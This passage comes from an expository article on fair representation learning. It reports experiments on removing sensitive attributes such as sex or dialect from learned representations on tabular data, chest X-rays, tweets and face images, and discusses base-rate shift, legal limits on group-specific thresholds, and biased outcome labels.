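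Pairing by rank probably explains much of the extra loss. On Adult, a one-unit rise in the score (on a log-odds scale) should go with a one-unit rise in the log-odds of a high income. Among women, the actual rise was 0.96 after ordinary training and 0.06 after marginal removal. Marginal removal had made the scores almost uninformative about women's incomes, as one would expect if the same code described different kinds of women and men.

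### Chest X-rays

The X-ray tasks used CheXpert with sex as S, and half of the images of women with the condition were deleted. Edema (fluid in the lungs) then appeared in 21% of the test images of women and 31% of those of men. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), the shares were 9% and 16%. The flows transformed the representations of an ordinary diagnostic network.

| | Ordinary training | Marginal version | Class-conditional version |
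| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edema: probe's AUROC for sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Edema: demographic parity gap | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema: equalized odds gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Edema: calibration gap | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Edema: diagnostic AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cardiomegaly: probe's AUROC for sex | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Cardiomegaly: equalized odds gap | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
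| Cardiomegaly: diagnostic AUROC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Here even marginal removal narrowed the equalized odds gap, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. The base rates are closer together than in the Dutch data, so parity and equalized odds conflict less. The diagnostic network's predictions had also differed between the sexes more than the difference in disease rates required, so both criteria could improve.

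A weaker marginal penalty reduced the equalized-odds gap further. For edema, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.02 at γ = 0.5, then rose to 0.05 at γ = 0.95, probably because a gradual move from the ordinary model towards parity passes close to equalized odds on the way. At γ = 0.5, the model had a parity gap of 0.07 and a calibration gap of 0.06.

Removal was only approximate on the X-rays, and fairer error rates did not always mean that the attribute was gone. With gradient reversal, the older adversarial method, the equalized odds gaps were only 0.03 and 0.04, but new probes still identified sex with an AUROC of about 0.95. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many of the fairness gains in earlier papers came from such incomplete removal. Gaps can also be smaller because a model diagnoses less well, as explained in the section on tabular data.

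They also ran 51 configurations of various methods, once each, on edema with the natural base rates. Obliviator brought the probes to between 0.50 and 0.51 but lowered the diagnostic AUROC from 0.84 to about 0.75. A method that adds noise also brought the probes close to chance, but it failed when the probe was given the average representation or repeated draws for the same patient.

Class-conditional invariance can obscure how severe a patient's disease is, which error rates do not measure. Suppose men with edema tend to have a more severe form than women with edema. Z must have the same distribution for both sexes, so the encoder has to give some women with mild edema the same representation as men with severe edema. A doctor could then no longer judge severity from Z without knowing the patient's sex.

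### Changed base rates

Marginal invariance holds only for the population on which the developers achieved it. The distribution of Z in group s is a mixture,

P(z | s) = π_s P(z | Y=1, s) + (1 − π_s) P(z | Y=0, s).

If the disease becomes more common among women only, the weights of the mixture change for women, and the two groups' overall distributions diverge. Class-conditional invariance still holds because it concerns only the separate distributions for ill and healthy patients, and a higher disease rate among women does not change what ill women look like. It could still fail if, for instance, a new hospital saw milder cases.

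Parikh and colleagues trained on tabular data with equal base rates across groups, then increased the difference between groups in the test data. The marginal version's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional version's equalized odds gap stayed small (0.05 before the change and 0.03 after), but its parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. A lender that certified marginal invariance on last year's applicants would therefore have to check it again whenever repayment rates changed in one group.

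### When removal can improve accuracy

When training and test data come from the same distribution, removing S can't make a model more accurate for the group it serves badly, although developers often hope it will. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, assuming an ideal network that encodes only information that helps to predict Y. If the network doesn't encode S, there is nothing to remove. If it does, S helps to predict Y in the training data and is equally useful in the matching test data, so removing it must lose relevant information.

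Real networks do not meet that assumption. As the section on X-rays showed, even an encoder trained on everyday photographs contains information about race. Removing unused information may not lower accuracy, and with limited training data it might reduce overfitting. But no encoder can add information about Y that the input lacks, so the best achievable accuracy cannot rise.

Removal can help if S is a misleading clue in the training data and the test data are free of that link, as with the coloured digits in *Learning Not to Learn*. Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays and on images of the skin and retina, using that adversarial method and a class-conditional one. They introduced one of three biases into one group's training data and tested the models on unaltered images:

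- Presentation: they corrupted the group's images, so the disease looked different in that group.
- Prevalence: they dropped some of the group's images, which changed its base rate.
- Annotation: they corrupted some of the group's labels.

The adversarial method raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only under the presentation bias, and only if S was easy to predict from the images. Where S was hard to predict, removing S made accuracy substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the few traces of S were mixed up with signs of disease. When Jones and colleagues trained and tested on unaltered data, accuracy stayed about the same or fell for both groups in all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, as their proof predicts.

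These experiments measure the effect of adversarial training, which may have left much of S in the representation. The favourable case is also hard to recognise in practice, because a developer rarely knows which biases the training data contain. A developer who had unbiased data could train on them instead.

### Less leakage without fairer decisions

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) directly compared leakage with fairness for eight ways of training a classifier. They used tweets, with dialect as a stand-in for race, and the Bias in Bios biographies, with gender as S. In the training tweets, one group wrote 80% of the happy messages and the other wrote 80% of the sad ones, while the test tweets were balanced. The table shows six of these methods. The gap is the difference between groups in true positive rates, combined over all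 classes, and leakage is the accuracy of a new neural network at predicting S.

| | Tweets: gap | Tweets: leakage | Biographies: gap | Biographies: leakage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 38.8 points | 87.9% | 14.9 points | 98.0% |
| INLP | 14.4 points | 86.7% | 11.4 points | 97.6% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 points | 78.8% | 9.4 points | 88.6% |
| FairBatch | 9.4 points | 88.4% | 10.5 points | 98.0% |
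| Gate | 9.9 points | 100.0% | 9.6 points | 100.0% |
| Contrastive, aimed at parity | 11.9 points | 54.2% | 15.7 points | 76.3% |

FairBatch changes how often training uses examples from each group, and does not try to hide S. Gate gives S to the classifier and balances the training data. Both were among the fairest methods, although S was fully recoverable from Gate's representations. Shen and colleagues' contrastive method mixes the groups' representations but keeps those for different outcomes apart. It leaked by far the least information about S, but on the biographies its gap was slightly larger than with ordinary training.

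Across the methods, the correlation between low leakage and fairness was 0.07 on the tweets and −0.22 on the biographies. These figures are imprecise because so few methods were compared, and the individual comparisons are more informative. On the tweets, the contrastive method made decisions much fairer than ordinary training did, so removal can help, but FairBatch made them fairer still without removing the sensitive attribute.

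Shen and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's failure on the biographies to the large number of professions, 28. The method may also fail because it is designed to make Z look the same for all men and all women, while the gap is measured between men and women within a profession. Many professions have different shares of men and women, so making Z look the same overall conflicts with reducing the gap within each profession, for the same reason as in the disease example.

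### Parity by inferring the attribute

A network can even reach demographic parity by encoding S more strongly. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CelebA with a penalty on the difference between groups' rates of positive predictions. For each of 72 pairs of attributes, with one as the task and the other as S, they tried 12 penalty strengths. In 71 of the pairs, a linear probe on the final representation tended to predict S better as the penalty grew. For networks trained to predict attractiveness, the probe's accuracy at predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

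The most accurate way to achieve parity is to use a different threshold for each group. A network that does not receive S can imitate this by inferring S from the photograph and adjusting the score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

where f is the ordinary score, g is close to 1 if the person appears to be a man and close to 0 if not, and the prediction is positive if F is above zero. Suppose a₁ = 0.8 and a₂ = −0.2. A photograph with f = −0.5 then gets a final score of 0.1 if the network infers a man and −0.7 if it infers a woman.

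Lohaus and colleagues found that this formula reproduced the penalised network's decisions about as well as a second network trained in the same way. They then replaced g for each person with the typical value for the other gender. For the fairest networks, this changed up to 30% of the formula's decisions, rather than the network's own, while retraining the network from a different random starting point changed about 7%. The swap changed far fewer decisions in a task where the penalty had barely reduced the parity gap.

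US law often forbids treating people differently by race or sex, even to correct an imbalance. A 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, bars employers from using different cut-off scores for such groups in employment tests. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks that infer people's race or sex and treat them differently because of it are likely to be unlawful in many situations, while EU law is more permissive.

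They do not expect the same result for methods that remove S from the final representation, though these methods might still infer S in earlier layers. Fair normalizing flows don't need to infer S, because they use it to choose each person's encoder. Two people with identical records but different sexes can therefore receive different decisions, even though nobody can tell their sex from Z.

### When the recorded outcomes are unfair

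All the accuracy figures above, and the bound on error rates, treat the recorded outcome Y as correct. If past discrimination shaped the records, agreement with them is the wrong standard. Suppose 30% of each group deserves promotion, but biased managers promoted everyone who deserved it in group 0 and only a third of those who deserved it in group 1. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 10%. A classifier that identified exactly the people who deserved promotion would satisfy parity and make no real errors, but measured against the records, its error rate in group 1 would be 20%, the minimum in the bound. That 20% is made up entirely of deserving people the managers didn't promote.

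Jones and colleagues point out that test data usually come from the same records as the training data and share their bias. A high test score may therefore only mean that a model has reproduced the discrimination. In that case, a drop in measured accuracy is not an argument against parity. Equalized odds does not protect against this bias either, because it also relies on the recorded outcomes.

But parity does not ensure good choices within each group. A model trained on the managers' decisions may still learn to prefer whatever they preferred in group 1, and so promote the right number of people but not the most deserving. The annotation experiments are consistent with this. When one group's labels were wrong, removing S brought little improvement when the model was tested on correct labels. Finding the people the managers overlooked would require better evidence about individuals, such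 as an assessment by someone who did not make the original decisions.

Records can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. The Dutch census may correctly show that 33% of women and 63% of men held high-level occupations, in a society that had given women fewer opportunities. An employer selecting people for training might reasonably want parity between women and men, and accept that its choices will match past careers less well. A hospital has no such reason to want parity if edema really is more common in men, because equal rates of diagnosis would then mean missed disease in men or false alarms in women. But if doctors had overlooked edema in women, the same difference would be a reason to correct the records. The records look the same in both cases, so choosing a fairness criterion requires knowing how the difference arose.
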